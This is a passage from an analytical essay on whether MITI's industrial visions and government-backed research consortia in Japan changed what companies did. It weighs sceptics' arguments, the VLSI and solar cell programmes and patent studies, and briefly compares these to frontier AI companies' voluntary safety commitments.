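Tax relief did not make up the difference. The American tax credit for research was more than twice as large as the Japanese one in total, and 45 per cent larger relative to research spending. A special Japanese tax break for computer makers, which had attracted much foreign attention, was worth at most 0.66 per cent of their revenue from computers.

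The supercomputer budget looks small on the same scale. Even if the six companies had received all ¥23 billion, each would have had a little over ¥400 million a year for nine years. At the prices in the Economist article, $5 million to $20 million a machine, the whole budget would have bought between five and twenty supercomputers.

Saxonhouse also doubted that the consortia prevented much duplicated research. In most of them, each company worked in its own laboratory and the members exchanged results at the end. A company can seldom use another's results unless it has a team working on the same problem, so the work is duplicated anyway. He found that two of MITI's large computing projects, one from the 1960s and one from the 1970s, had no joint laboratory and produced no patents from research that companies did together.

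MITI had wanted more from the computer makers. It spent ¥10 billion over five years on a large-computer project in that earlier period, hoping that Hitachi, NEC and Fujitsu would settle on a common architecture, or shared basic design. But IPSJ Computer Museum's *Launch of the large ultra-high-performance computer development project* points out that MITI would not be buying the computers. The state telephone company, by contrast, bought the machines from its own project. A company that gave up its own design for MITI would not have gained a customer.

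Miwa and Ramseyer looked for the penalties and reached the most sweeping conclusion. They assume that few companies follow unprofitable instructions unless forced to. MITI could force them only if politicians gave it the power, and Japanese voters kept electing a conservative party that did not want officials running the economy. But the party liked to take credit for growth, so politicians and officials told a story about wise planning. Miwa and Ramseyer think the story appealed to Marxist professors, who dominated Japanese social science, and that Western scholars then copied it.

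They also explain why a subsidy may change nothing. Suppose a shipping company plans to spend ¥10 billion on new ships, and the government offers it ¥2 billion in cheap loans to buy ships. The company takes the loans, spends ¥2 billion less of its own money, and buys the same ships it had planned. The shareholders are richer, but no ships have been added. A subsidy changes the company's plans only if it makes it worth buying a ship the company had decided against.

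Several of their cases concern penalties. In 1965 and 1966 the oil refiner Idemitsu refused to follow production limits that the other large refiners had set through their trade association. The association asked MITI to make Idemitsu comply. MITI pleaded and negotiated but never threatened the company, and it gave up the limits in September 1966. A few years later MITI did try to use its trade powers, refusing to license exhibits for trade fairs in Beijing and Shanghai because the shipment would have broken a Western agreement on exports to communist countries. A Tokyo court ruled the refusal illegal in 1969.

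In *The Fable of the Keiretsu*, Miwa and Ramseyer (2004) go so far as to write that the government "never seriously guided or intervened" in the Japanese economy.

### Premises and objections

Put together, the sceptics' argument runs like this:

1. The government spent too little to change what large companies did.
2. MITI could rarely punish a company that refused.
3. Companies in the joint projects shared little that mattered to them.
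4. So companies that took part were mostly doing what they would have done anyway.

Saxonhouse himself supplies the best objection to the premise about money. He thinks that until the 1970s a small amount of government support for a new industry could work as a signal that changed where banks lent. Companies depended on a few heavily regulated banks, the stock market was too weak to pick out promising industries, and established companies in a bank's own business group tended to take the money that newer industries needed. From the late 1970s, deregulation let companies raise money by selling shares and bonds in Japan and abroad, so signals to banks lost their effect.

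His spending figures also come mostly from around 1989. He notes that in the 1950s and 1960s the government widely used tax-free reserves and faster write-offs, which had become marginal by 1982. So the premise is sound for the 1980s but much weaker for the years when MITI wrote its first visions. Miwa and Ramseyer would dispute that it is weaker for the earlier years, because they hold that banks lent at market interest rates on their own judgement of risk, so there would have been no queue of borrowers for the government to reorder.

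The sharpest critic on penalties is Puchniak, whose *A Skeptic's Guide to Miwa and Ramseyer's "The Fable of the Keiretsu"* (2007) reviews the book version of Miwa and Ramseyer's argument. He accepts much of their evidence but thinks it proves less than they say. He agrees that scholars had exaggerated the government's role, but says a flawed description of something does not prove it never existed.

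Puchniak's best example is about business groups. Miwa and Ramseyer reported that "only" 738 of 1,098 suppliers to Japan's carmakers were tied to a single carmaker, and treated this as evidence against the idea of exclusive groups. Puchniak points out that 738 is a large majority. The same reasoning applies to MITI. Sumitomo and Idemitsu got their way, but a handful of victories over the ministry don't show how often other companies gave in quietly.

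Puchniak also asks why so many of Japan's best students competed to work for a government with no power. Miwa and Ramseyer could answer that officials had prestige and could expect good jobs in business after they retired. But companies presumably hired retired officials because they thought them useful, and it is harder to see why they would be useful if the ministries did not matter.

Puchniak's criticism damages the claim that the government never seriously intervened, but the sceptics do not need that claim. The visions would still have been mostly for show if companies seldom gave up anything important, which could be true even if MITI had some power but did not use it to make them. The criticism does less damage to this weaker claim.

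Miwa and Ramseyer also argue from logic. Johnson's followers called Japanese policy "market conforming". Miwa and Ramseyer reply that a policy either changes what the market would have done, and so does not conform to it, or changes nothing, and so has no effect. This overlooks cases like that of the chipmaker and the computer makers, which each hold back until a shared forecast persuades them that the other will invest. The vision changes what both sides do, even though neither obeys anyone or makes a sacrifice, and each could truthfully say that it did what was profitable.

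So even if companies did only what was in their interest, it does not follow that they would have done it anyway, which the sceptics' conclusion requires. The sceptics can fairly ask for a real case in which Japanese companies were stuck in this way until MITI freed them. Without one, the coordination explanation remains a possibility that the sceptics have not ruled out.

The premise about sharing has the clearest evidence against it. Companies can divide up a job sensibly without sharing their work with each other, and the supercomputer project met its target. IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of Project on High-Speed Calculation for Science and Engineering* records that the finished system, PHI, ran at more than 10 gigaflops. The project also developed very fast chips in gallium arsenide, in which electrons move more easily than in silicon, and a satellite image processor with 4,096 small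 processors.

The companies may also have learned something. A short account of Japanese supercomputing on Netlib, an online library for scientific computing, partly attributes the similarities between the Japanese makers' machines to such projects. PHI and NEC's SX-3 both had four main processors, which is consistent with this, though four may simply have been what engineers could manage at the time. The account also attributes the companies' willingness to join to the loyalty typical of Japanese society, but that is hard to reconcile with Fujitsu's treatment of its guests.

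Callon's side can reply that a prototype can meet its target without changing what companies sell. Settling the dispute would require knowing how the same companies would have fared without the project, and neither the anecdotes nor the speed records can show that.

Callon's four consortia may not represent industrial policy as a whole. MIT Technology Review's reviewer admired his research but found his habit of generalizing from them "annoying". Callon had chosen the hardest cases, where success depended on a single unproven technology and the members were direct rivals. According to the reviewer, MITI did better with declining industries such as shipbuilding, coal and textiles, and with simpler products such as fax machines and video recorders. JETRO, the government's trade promotion agency, also did useful work with large companies in Thailand, Malaysia and Indonesia, where its offices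 gave other Japanese firms technical help, investment advice and introductions to local partners.

This is a fair criticism of Callon's title and of readers who took the book as proof that industrial policy never works. It does little to answer the sceptics' main point, because the reviewer attributes the successes to lower stakes that made cooperation easier, which amounts to saying that c was small. Callon's critics have a stronger case against the word "show". Nobody was pretending to cooperate, and cooperation can be worthwhile even when each company gives up little for it, as was probably true of a shared office in Bangkok.

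### How far the sceptics' case reaches

The sceptics disagree about whether the agreement was always mostly for show. Miwa and Ramseyer think it was. Saxonhouse thinks that government signals mattered into the 1970s, and that the consortia of the 1960s and 1970s at least accompanied real successes, such as the first sophisticated Japanese computers. Callon thinks MITI was once very good at promoting Japanese companies abroad but failed later, largely because it kept to long-term plans after the technology had changed. If Saxonhouse and Callon are right, c was near zero only in the later years, or only for the parts of each request that companies chose to honour.

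There is strong evidence, from people who were there, that the 1980s consortia involved little cooperation. For the 1960s, the evidence is mainly a few well-documented refusals and an argument about what voters wanted.

The account also has trouble explaining why the agreement ended. If companies had only ever agreed to what already suited them, they gave up nothing by agreeing and had no reason to stop. Yet Saxonhouse reports that by the 1980s and 1990s large companies were even more reluctant than before to join MITI's projects, because they now had research and factories around the world and more secrets to lose. Callon adds that once Japan's electronics companies had drawn level with the Americans, they saw one another as their main competitors. Both observations mean that the disadvantages of cooperating grew until companies refused, which implies that they were once small enough for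 companies to agree.

### What a signature is worth

The sceptics' case suggests a way to judge any voluntary scheme, even for people who reject much of it. Suppose half the companies in an industry would keep a promise when doing so hurt them, half would not, and an outsider cannot tell which are which. If the promise covers only what all of them already do, all of them will sign, and the outsider's estimate that any one signer would keep its word under pressure stays at 50 per cent.

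Now suppose the promise is expensive, so 90 per cent of the committed companies sign but only 10 per cent of the others do. If there are 50 companies in each group, 45 committed ones and 5 others sign, so a signer is 90 per cent likely to be committed. Signing is informative in this case because the expense gives some companies a reason not to sign.

A firm may also accept a burdensome agreement because it fears a penalty, in which case its commitment will last about as long as the penalty does. And an agreement that is easy to sign can become burdensome later, as the steelmakers' output limits did for Sumitomo once demand recovered in 1966.

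To judge a promise, an outsider needs to know what the company was doing before it signed, what rivals that did not sign are doing, and what the company has spent, delayed or disclosed because of the promise. A frontier AI company that already tests its models for dangerous abilities gives up nothing by promising to test them, but it does give something up if it promises to let outsiders see the results, or to hold back a model that fails while a competitor releases one.

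Fujitsu would have looked fully cooperative on a list of the supercomputer project's members. It joined, built hardware under contract and let its rivals' engineers onto its site, but it withheld the information that the other members needed from it.

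## Third account: agreement ended when the common goal was reached

If the visions had never required much of companies, it is hard to see why companies stopped caring about them. On the third account, MITI and the companies really did agree, because both could see which industries the United States and Europe had and Japan lacked, and each gained by working towards them together. Once Japan had those industries, there was no obvious next target, so the gain from cooperating, b in the compliance condition, shrank.

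This account has to be pieced together from sources written at different times. Political scientists writing in the late 1980s described how the agreement worked, before the visions had visibly lost their influence. The evidence about how it ended is later, and much of it comes from the ministry's own historians.

### Persuasion and bargaining

By the late 1980s scholars had noticed that the Japanese state looked weak on paper. Broadbent (2000), in *The Japanese Network State in U.S. Comparison*, lists the signs: few officials, a small budget, weak legal powers and much infighting between and within ministries. This was hard to reconcile with Johnson's account of a ministry that steered industry through its powers. Okimoto (1989), in *Between MITI and the Market*, argued instead that officials chose their own policies but carried them out by persuading companies, using informal ties both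 sides had built over years. He wrote that the state had "no choice but to rely on consensus, habits of compliance, and voluntary cooperation".

To measure such ties, Broadbent surveyed 122 organisations active in Japanese labour policy in the 1980s and 117 in the United States, asking each which of the others would return a favour. In the United States, almost no organisations except unions expected this of one another, whereas in Japan nearly all did, including ministries, business associations and political parties. Japanese organisations were also more likely to exchange important information if they had such ties to the same third organisation, and the Ministry of Labour linked business and the unions. Public political support, however, ran through a separate network centred on the political parties.

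The survey covers labour policy, so it is only indirect evidence about MITI, but it suggests why rival companies might have wanted a ministry involved. Broadbent cites psychological research in which Japanese people trusted one another less than Americans did, unless someone guaranteed the relationship.

Okimoto traced the habits of compliance to values that Japanese society had formed over more than a thousand years. Such old values cannot explain why an agreement faded within about a decade. The ties between government and industry also seem to have lasted longer than their influence. Broadbent points out that the network model could not readily explain why the Ministry of Finance failed to persuade banks to stop making bad loans in the 1990s. Good connections make agreement easier to reach, but the two sides still need something to agree about.

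Samuels (1987), in *The Business of the Japanese State*, saw more bargaining than persuasion. He asked why the Japanese state did not take part in the energy market itself, even though Japan depended heavily on imported energy and state energy companies were common in other industrial democracies. Using archives and more than 100 interviews with industrialists and government planners, he reconstructed the politics of coal, oil, electricity and alternative energy. He found that bargaining among officials, politicians and businessmen had repeatedly weakened proposals for state control into less direct measures.

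Samuels called this arrangement "reciprocal consent". The state gets jurisdiction, meaning a recognised right to be involved in an industry, and the companies keep control of it. For example, an oil refiner might accept MITI's licensing of refineries, which protects it from new competitors, and still decide where to buy its crude. The two sides renegotiate the terms constantly, and Samuels thought the outcome depended on factors such as the structure of the market, its openness, the timing of the country's development and the ruling coalition. The bargain can lapse, because a company that no longer needs anything from the ministry has little reason to keep granting it jurisdiction.

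Harris (1988), reviewing the book in the *Energy Journal*, admired the history but found some of the theory confusing. Samuels agreed with Johnson that Japanese policy was "market-conforming", though Harris thought some readers would see policies negotiated to suit the main companies. Even on that reading, the companies had a large b as well as a small c. They gave up little because they kept control, which might seem to help the sceptics, but they also gained a state that acted as their partner and guarantor when other governments were setting up competitors to private firms.

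### Why catching up made agreement easy

*Development state evolving* (Okazaki 2017) dates Japan's entry into the high-income countries to 1977 and its overtaking of Britain in income per head to 1979. In 1870 Japan's income per head had been 23 per cent of Britain's. For most of the years between, the country's leaders had a clear goal. The five-year plan that the cabinet adopted in 1955 aimed to pay for imports without foreign aid or the US Army's special orders, so officials would be able to tell when they had succeeded. It called for exports to move from light industry, which poorer countries were learning to do for themselves, to heavy industry, especially steel and machinery.

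Moving into new industries did make Japan richer. Okazaki calculates that output per worker in the private sector rose from ¥213,000 in 1955 to ¥926,000 in 1975, at 1955 prices. About 29 per cent of the increase came from workers moving to industries with higher or faster-growing productivity, and the rest from improvements within each industry. But much of that movement was out of farming. Within the secondary sector, which is mainly manufacturing, movement between industries accounted for only about 9 per cent of the gain. The visions were largely about which manufacturing industries to favour, so even a perfect list could not have raised productivity much by moving workers between industries.

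The value of a common target also depends on how far behind a country is. Suppose that one of three new technologies will become the next big industry, and nobody can tell which. If a ministry persuades three companies to back the same one, all three will fail two times out of three. If each company backs a different one, one of them is certain to succeed. A country that is catching up does not have this problem, because companies elsewhere have already tried the alternatives. Its companies lose little by making the same choice, and they can share the cost of learning. At the frontier, the ministry's advice is worth less even if the ministry is as competent as before.

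### How a shared forecast becomes a reason to invest

Since the 1990s, sociologists of technology have studied how forecasts affect the people who hear them, in a field they call the sociology of expectations. Its central idea is that when people portray a future in a certain way, others act on it now, for instance by investing, and so help bring it about (Nerlich, 2017). In *A Sociology of Expectations*, Brown and Michael (2003) describe their approach as looking at the future instead of into it, because they study what a forecast gets people to do, whether or not it turns out to be right. Forecasts matter most before there is a product, when investors have no sales figures to go on. Promises can also make a new technology look like a necessity and so bring many organisations' expectations into line (Joly and Le Renard, 2021).

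This resembles the earlier example of the chipmaker and the computer makers, each waiting for the other to invest. The sociologists pay more attention to what happens afterwards. Borup and Konrad (2004), in *Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy*, describe a cycle that starts with a vague promise, such as that sunlight will one day replace oil. Funders and researchers turn the promise into requirements, such as a price per watt that a solar panel has to reach. The requirements justify a protected space with its own budget and research project. If things go well, the results lead to a new promise that is closer to what engineers can do, and the cycle starts again.

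The gap does not always shrink. Borup and Konrad also describe cycles of hype and disappointment, in which expectations build for years and then fairly suddenly stop coordinating anyone, though they may recover later in a different form. According to Brown and Michael, failed expectations have sometimes badly damaged the credibility of whole professions and institutions, which presumably makes their next promise harder to believe.

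Even without a collapse, shared expectations need maintenance. Ergen and Umemura (2021), in *Shifting patterns of expectations management in innovation policy*, draw on the sociologist Jens Beckert to explain why. Forecasts influence where money goes, so companies and ministries fight over them, even when they all want the joint project to succeed. Somebody has to keep collecting information, settle disputes and change the target when a technology disappoints. In Japan, industry associations, deliberation councils and study groups did much of this work.

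This theory is easy to overstate. People remember the forecasts that came true, and in hindsight a successful forecast looks as if it caused the success. Ergen and Umemura acknowledge that the field has had trouble producing general findings about the effects of expectations.

### A vision without industries to build

In its July 1990 vision, the Industrial Structure Council set three goals: to contribute to international society, to give the Japanese people a relaxed and affluent life, and to lay secure foundations for long-term growth. It described a "paradox of affluence", in which people could buy ever more sophisticated goods while their free time, housing and working conditions got worse. It blamed a society that put production ahead of daily life. The council expected services to take a larger share of the economy, but its emphasis had moved from new growth industries to the way people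 lived.

A chipmaker could act on the 1971 vision by building a factory. It is less clear what the same company should have done to achieve the goal of a relaxed and affluent life. It could have shortened working hours, but that would have raised its costs without giving it anything new to sell. Some of the new goals would therefore have benefited other people at companies' expense.

MITI's official historians write that the document did not attract widespread attention, perhaps because people did not want to hear that the years of growth were ending. They also judge that no vision after the 1980s conveyed a sense of purpose comparable to the earlier ones. This is stronger evidence than their praise of the ministry elsewhere, since the ministry commissioned them and they had no obvious reason to play down its visions. But it is a judgement about mood, and they do not report how many companies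 had planned their investments around any of the visions.

A subcommittee that the council set up in October 1992 went further. In recommendations published in November 1993, it dropped several assumptions behind earlier policy. Companies in declining industries had been able to cut output together to support prices because few imports reached Japan, but in an open market each company would have to decide on its own cuts. Officials had also been able to anticipate which industries would replace the declining ones, but the subcommittee thought it was no longer clear which industries would grow.

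The subcommittee mostly proposed changes to rules through deregulation, stricter antitrust enforcement, and reform of company law, employment and finance. Its final report in 1994 made this the ministry's general approach. Companies would find the new industries, and the government would try to build a market in which they could.

MITI and business had lost their common view of what to build, but they could still agree on rules when they wanted the same thing. Large companies wanted the government to relax the antitrust limits on how many shares they could hold in other firms, and MITI wanted to lift the ban on pure holding companies, which exist only to own other companies. A study group set up by MITI recommended both changes in February 1995, and parliament passed them in a modified form in June 1997. Neither change required companies to invest in anything or share information with rivals.

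### Recession, factories abroad and trade friction

Several other things happened to Japan in the same years that might have weakened the visions, most obviously the recession. Growth fell to 1.9 per cent in 1992 and below 1 per cent in 1993, and in August 1993 the yen reached a record of 100.40 to the dollar, which hurt exporters. Large companies closed factories and cut thousands of jobs. The recession probably helps to explain why later documents had so little effect, since companies that were closing factories had little interest in plans for new ones. It cannot explain why the council had already stopped naming industries, because the council wrote its 1990 vision before the recession, when the mood was still that of the boom. A severe shock also need not end a vision, since MITI kept working from its 1970s vision through the oil crisis of 1973.

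The move abroad is a better candidate. After an international agreement in 1985 pushed up the yen, Japanese companies increasingly built factories abroad instead of exporting from Japan. By 2000 Japan's net income from overseas investment, $71 billion, was about as large as its trade surplus. A company building its next factory in Thailand has little reason to care about a document on which industries Japan should have.

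This cause is hard to separate from catch-up, since companies could expand abroad partly because they had caught up. If the move abroad was decisive, companies that stayed at home should have kept following the ministry's lead, whereas if reaching the frontier was decisive, they should have drifted away too, at least in industries where Japan led the world. The reluctant large companies that Saxonhouse described fit both explanations, since they had caught up and expanded abroad. The question remains open until someone compares the companies that expanded abroad with those that stayed at home.

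Trade friction may explain why MITI published no list of target industries. Japan's trade surplus passed $100 billion in the early 1990s, and in July 1993 Prime Minister Miyazawa and President Clinton agreed on a framework for talks that included reducing it. The 1990 vision cited friction with other countries as a main reason for reform. Under this pressure, a ministry would have been unwise to publish a list of industries in which it meant to overtake the United States. MITI may have favoured some industries without naming them. If so, the missing list is weaker evidence that no common target existed than it first seems.

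MITI still did some of its work openly, though. In 1990, the year of the lifestyle vision, it brought leading companies together in a new solar cell consortium.

### Solar cells: a target that lasted thirty years

Solar cells are a useful test of this account because no country was using them to generate electricity on a large scale, so Japan had no established foreign industry to copy. If companies and officials could agree only while catching up with other countries, they should have done badly with solar cells.

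Ergen and Umemura follow the Japanese programme from 1974, when the government launched the Sunshine Project to develop new sources of energy after the first oil crisis. At first, most of the solar money went to plants that used the sun's heat to make steam and drive turbines. These failed, and at the end of the decade officials moved the budget to photovoltaic cells, which turn light directly into electricity. Speakers in parliament said in 1981 that the cost of the cells would have to fall to a hundredth of its level before they could be widely used on the grid.

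Companies did not wait for that and developed a cheaper, less efficient cell made of amorphous silicon, which was good enough for calculators and watches. These products became the technology's first mass market, and for a time they made Sanyo the world's largest manufacturer of solar cells. Private spending on research passed public spending as early as 1981. Officials wanted electricity for the grid and companies wanted cells for calculators, but they agreed for the time being because both wanted better and cheaper cells.

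Officials also kept revising the forecast. Roughly every four or five years from 1971, a government agency ran a Delphi survey, which asks many experts when they expect a technology to arrive and combines their answers. An agency under MITI organised research consortia around particular types of cell and around manufacturing problems. When amorphous silicon proved mostly unsuitable for large-scale electricity generation, MITI kept the target. The consortium it formed in 1990 included makers of machine tools, metals, chemicals and ceramics as well as electronics firms, and by 1996 the ministry's solar programmes involved 65 companies.

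Not every participant shared the target. The electricity utilities' "voluntary" agreement with the government to credit households for solar power fed into the grid had little effect. From 1994 MITI paid up to half the cost of an installation and reduced the subsidy in steps as prices fell. By 2005 the price of a system had dropped from ¥3.7 million per kilowatt to ¥660,000, the government had subsidised about 200,000 installations, and Japanese manufacturers dominated the world market.

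Then the government withdrew the subsidy. Policymakers argued that the industry no longer needed it, while technical experts were less sure the industry was mature. The utilities were increasingly hostile. Keidanren, whose members include the utilities, ran newspaper advertisements telling readers that environmental policies would reduce economic output and raise their energy bills. Installations fell, and manufacturers slowed their expansion. The government brought back generous support in 2012, after the Fukushima nuclear disaster, but the programme did not recover its earlier momentum.

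Japan's solar programme supports the third account but also corrects it. Agreement on solar lasted through the 1990s, when the general visions had lost their influence, so reaching the technological frontier did not end cooperation everywhere. A foreign model to copy was useful but not essential. The programme had a target that everyone could check, the cost per watt, and for thirty years it was clearly unmet. Cooperation ended when one side decided that the work was finished and the other disagreed.

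An American plan to make solar panels cheaper lost its supporters while the price was still far above its goal. Space engineers, manufacturers and utilities agreed at a conference in October 1973 to cut the cost to 50 cents a watt by 1985. Between 1975 and 1977 the price fell from about $30 to $15. By the late 1970s, however, officials feared that large government purchases would lock in an immature technology, researchers had gone back to looking for new materials, and many activists wanted small systems off the grid. Ergen and Umemura blame administrators for not adapting the plan when challenges and conflicts arose.

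Subsidies offer a simpler explanation for part of this, because ending one will reduce sales whatever people believe about the future. Around 2000 the German government raised the price it guaranteed for solar electricity almost sevenfold. Demand rose sharply, and every German manufacturer announced new capacity, although the utilities repeatedly tried to block the programme. Ergen and Umemura chose successful episodes and say that their study cannot decide between rival explanations. Their strongest evidence that expectations mattered comes from Japan in the 1980s, when private research kept growing without large subsidies for buyers.

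Agreement also had a drawback. Ergen and Umemura suspect that the broad participation of Japanese industry repeatedly held back the government's ambitions, though it may have kept companies committed. Umemura (2016), in *Policy Regimes, Shifts, and Networks of Innovation*, describes the expectations of government, industry, academia and consumers as often conflicting. Even in the successful years, people kept arguing, but they also kept finding a version of the target that enough of them could work towards.

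### Finding a target that both sides still share

The officials and companies in a voluntary scheme may want the same thing when they sign and different things later. A target that anyone can check helps, because both sides can then at least argue about the same number. It also helps to ask each side, separately and more than once, what it would count as success. By 2005, Japanese officials and the solar industry's experts would have given different answers, and the subsidy ended before they settled the difference.

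In solar cells, the companies' own research budgets were better evidence on that question than any agreement was. The utilities had signed an agreement but had no use for what it was meant to achieve.

The same thing could happen with AI safety. A frontier AI company and a government may both want a reliable test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. While neither has one, both gain from working on it together. Once the company is satisfied with its own test, it has less to gain from the joint work, even if the officials are not satisfied.

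## Did government-backed research cooperation change what companies did?

Sceptics argue that companies joined MITI's research projects only to do what they had already planned. If so, joining should have made no difference to their research. Economists can test this by comparing the patents of companies that joined with those of similar companies that stayed out. The most famous project developed advanced chips between 1976 and 1980, and even Callon counted it a partial success, though he thought most of the cooperation was for show.

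### The chip project of 1976–1980

In 1975 there were rumours in Japan that IBM would bring out computers by 1980 that used very large-scale integration (VLSI) chips, which packed far more circuits onto a piece of silicon than earlier chips had. *From Imitation to Innovation* (Sakakibara, 1983) describes the response, drawing on interviews with participants and the VLSI project's internal records. Politicians in the ruling Liberal Democratic Party wanted the computer makers to work in one joint laboratory. The companies opposed this because they wanted subsidies and a free hand. MITI was doubtful too, since it had sorted the same firms into pairs a few years earlier and even the partners had cooperated little.

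The party insisted on the laboratory, and the companies gave way to get the money. Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba became members. Oki Electric, which had belonged to one of the earlier pairs, had to stay out because it was in serious financial difficulty.

Over four years the project spent about ¥70 billion, of which ¥30 billion came from the government as interest-free loans. METI now puts the figures at ¥73 billion and ¥29 billion. It also estimates that government subsidies to the five companies in the years around the project never exceeded 0.5 per cent of their sales. That share is small partly because the companies were highly diversified and the project paid for only one of their activities. According to Sakakibara, the project's annual spending was two or three times what the five would otherwise have been likely to spend on semiconductor research. If that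 is right, the government's loans alone, at about ¥7.5 billion a year, roughly matched the companies' normal budgets for chip research. Miwa and Ramseyer's shipping company could pocket a cheap loan because it had already planned to buy more ships than the loan covered, whereas the chipmakers had no plans on the scale of the project.

The five companies limited what they had to share by dividing the work. A joint laboratory of about 100 researchers, in a wing of NEC's research centre in Kawasaki, handled "common and basic" technology. Two group laboratories handled "applied" technology, one for Fujitsu, Hitachi and Mitsubishi Electric and the other for NEC and Toshiba. The group laboratories were spread over the companies' own sites and exchanged little information. The companies still took about half a year to agree on where to put the joint laboratory and about a year to choose its research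 topics. Masato Nebashi, the retired MITI official who ran the project, said the meetings looked like a quarrel.

Three of the joint laboratory's six teams worked on ways to draw extremely fine circuit patterns. Each team mixed people from several companies, though most usually came from the team leader's firm. Yasuo Tarui, the government engineer who managed the laboratory, listed the researchers he wanted and asked the companies to lend them. The companies went on evaluating their own people, because Nebashi feared that the researchers would otherwise feel cut off from their employers. All the teams opened their rooms to one another on Saturdays, and some research topics, such as the warping of silicon wafers, concerned every team. The researchers mixed more freely than the engineers on the supercomputer project, some of whom could not ride Fujitsu's bus. Nebashi spent much of the four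 years drinking with the researchers and listening to their complaints, which one participant called "management by whisky".

By March 1980 the project had built three kinds of equipment that used electron beams to draw lines a micrometre wide or less. It had also worked out how carbon and oxygen affect the quality of silicon, and had applied for more than 1,000 patents, about half of them from the joint laboratory. In Tarui's breakdown, 58 per cent of the applications named one person, 25 per cent named several people from the same company, and 16 per cent named people from different companies. Tarui admitted that the last figure might look low, but joint research produced no patents in the two computing projects that Saxonhouse examined.

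The project may have helped non-member companies the most. About fifty of them, including Canon, Olympus and Toppan Printing, helped the joint laboratory make experimental machines. Foreign suppliers sold 70 to 80 per cent of the chip-making equipment Japan bought in the project's first years, and about half by 1980. The equipment makers were suppliers to the five member chipmakers, so no member lost anything to a competitor by helping them.

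According to Callon, as reported by MIT Technology Review, the companies were willing to overlook their differences because MITI offered large subsidies when they were in a financial crisis and facing stronger competition from IBM. This fits the leverage account, because the companies had to accept the joint laboratory to get the loans. It also fits the catch-up account, since IBM gave all five the same target and deadline. It is harder to reconcile with the sceptics' view, because the companies did something they had openly opposed.

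Sakakibara accepts that money and competition from IBM mattered but thinks the joint laboratory mattered most. The group laboratories had the same funding and the same rival, yet their researchers exchanged little. The comparison is useful, but the companies had deliberately put the work they wanted to protect in the group laboratories, which accounts for part of the difference. Participants in a famous success may also give its management too much credit.

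The project's wider effects are harder to judge. METI points out that Japan's share of the world semiconductor market rose from 28 per cent in 1975 to 52 per cent in 1988, and that products using the results earned more than ¥2.2 trillion in the five years from 1983. But Japanese chipmakers might have grown quickly without the project. American companies were convinced it had helped and complained that it was unfair. According to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *The LSI Joint Research Laboratory and the Power of Cooperation*, the project became a major controversy in the trade dispute between the two countries. In January 1980 MITI agreed to license the patents to American firms.

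Japanese policymakers were convinced too. When the chip industry slumped in the 1990s, they launched what *Semiconductor Consortia in Japan* (Fujimura 2009) calls an "armada" of projects modelled on the VLSI project. But that project was unusual. MITI was subsidising about forty research associations at the time, and no other had a laboratory where all the members worked together. To learn what consortia normally did, one has to look at many of them.

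### Comparing members with non-members

Simply comparing consortium members with non-members would be misleading, because the companies that joined were mostly already good at research. If members file twice as many patents as non-members, they may have done so before they joined, in which case the gap is not evidence that the consortium helped. Consortia also tended to form in promising fields, where patenting might have risen without them.

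Branstetter and Sakakibara's *Japanese Research Consortia* (1997, final version 1998) was the first large statistical study of the question. (Mariko Sakakibara did not write the study of the chip project.) They concluded that companies that often took part in consortia spent more on research and got more patents out of a given research budget. They thought part of the gain came from companies learning from one another.

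The size of the effect depends on how strictly one controls for the quality of the companies. Branstetter and Sakakibara (1998), in *Supplemental Materials*, estimate it in several ways, using American patents that Japanese companies applied for between 1983 and 1989. These patents are a good measure because applying for them took extra effort, so companies mostly did it for their better ideas. In one estimate, each additional consortium a company belonged to was associated with about 3 per cent more patents for the same research spending. Another compares each company only with itself in other years, which removes any lasting difference between strong and weak companies. This lowers the estimate to 2.3 per cent, with a margin of error from zero to nearly 5 per cent.

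The effect on research spending is weaker. It is about 1.4 per cent per consortium in the first kind of comparison, but practically zero when each company is compared with itself and the calculation allows for the general rise in research spending in the late 1980s. The evidence that frequent members learned more from other companies' research also becomes too imprecise to rely on in this second kind of comparison. The finding on productivity narrowly survives the stricter test.

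Their later study, Branstetter and Sakakibara, in *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?* (2002), has a better design. They collected as complete a list as they could of the consortia of companies that the Japanese government had sponsored between 1980 and 1992, and had usable data for about 145. Officials at the Japanese Patent Office matched each consortium's goals to patent classes, so the authors could count patents in the field the consortium was working on and ignore the rest. They then handled the problem of better companies joining more often in three steps:

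1. They took account of how many patents each company had filed in the field during the five years before the consortium began.
2. They compared members with research-intensive companies that had not joined, to see how much patenting in the field was rising for everyone.
3. In the strictest version, they also removed any fixed difference between one company and another in each field, so that only changes over time counted.

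Suppose a member filed 100 patents a year in the field before the consortium and 130 during it, while a similar non-member went from 100 to 124. The field was growing by 24 per cent, and the member filed about 5 per cent more patents than that growth alone would have produced. The strictest version, using American patents, found an effect of about 5 per cent.

The less strict version gives much larger numbers, but they are hard to believe because they put members about 63 per cent ahead of comparable companies in the year the consortium began. No research project produces results that fast, so most of this lead must come from differences that existed when the companies joined.

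Even the 5 per cent could be too high, if companies tended to join just as they were about to step up their own work in the field. It could also be too low, because non-members may have learned from the consortium's results, which would narrow the gap. In addition, until 1990 the government often required the consortium to own the patents from its research, so those patents could not be credited to any one company.

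That ownership rule seems to have affected when companies filed patents. Members' lead over other companies shrank to about 14 per cent in the eighth year after a consortium began, then jumped to about 86 per cent in the ninth. Half of the consortia officially ended between four and eight years after they started, and the researchers suspect that companies held back useful discoveries until the consortium ended and they could own the patents themselves. The later figures cover only consortia that began by 1985, and companies may simply have needed time to build on what they had learned, but either explanation implies that members had learned something they thought worth patenting.

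This effect is small, but it rules out the sceptics' claim that the consortia did nothing. Much of the sceptics' description still holds, since companies seem to have kept their best discoveries from the other members whenever the rules gave them a reason to. Interviews with companies also revealed that they often ran a parallel programme of their own when a joint project looked commercially promising.

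Patents also measure only research. *Government-Sponsored Collaborative Research to Promote Information Technology* (Ray, 1993) describes Britain's attempt to copy the Japanese model. The Alvey Programme was a five-year scheme that began as a response to Japan's Fifth Generation computer project. Its evaluators credited it with creating new links between companies and universities and broadening the research base. But British companies lost market share while it was running, and some of the largest passed wholly or partly into foreign ownership.

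### Which industries got the state's money

Research consortia received only a small part of what the Japanese government spent on industry. Beason and Weinstein (1993; journal version 1996), in *Growth, Economies of Scale, and Targeting in Japan (1955-1990)*, studied the whole range of support. They measured how much better the government treated each industry than the average. For example, if public loans make up 10 per cent of all borrowing in a typical industry and 15 per cent in textiles, textiles are 5 points above average. They made the same comparison for taxes, subsidies and protection from imports.

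They found that a disproportionate amount of the support went to slow-growing industries and to industries where getting bigger did not lower costs, the opposite of what a ministry would want if it were picking the industries of the future. They also found no evidence that the support raised productivity.

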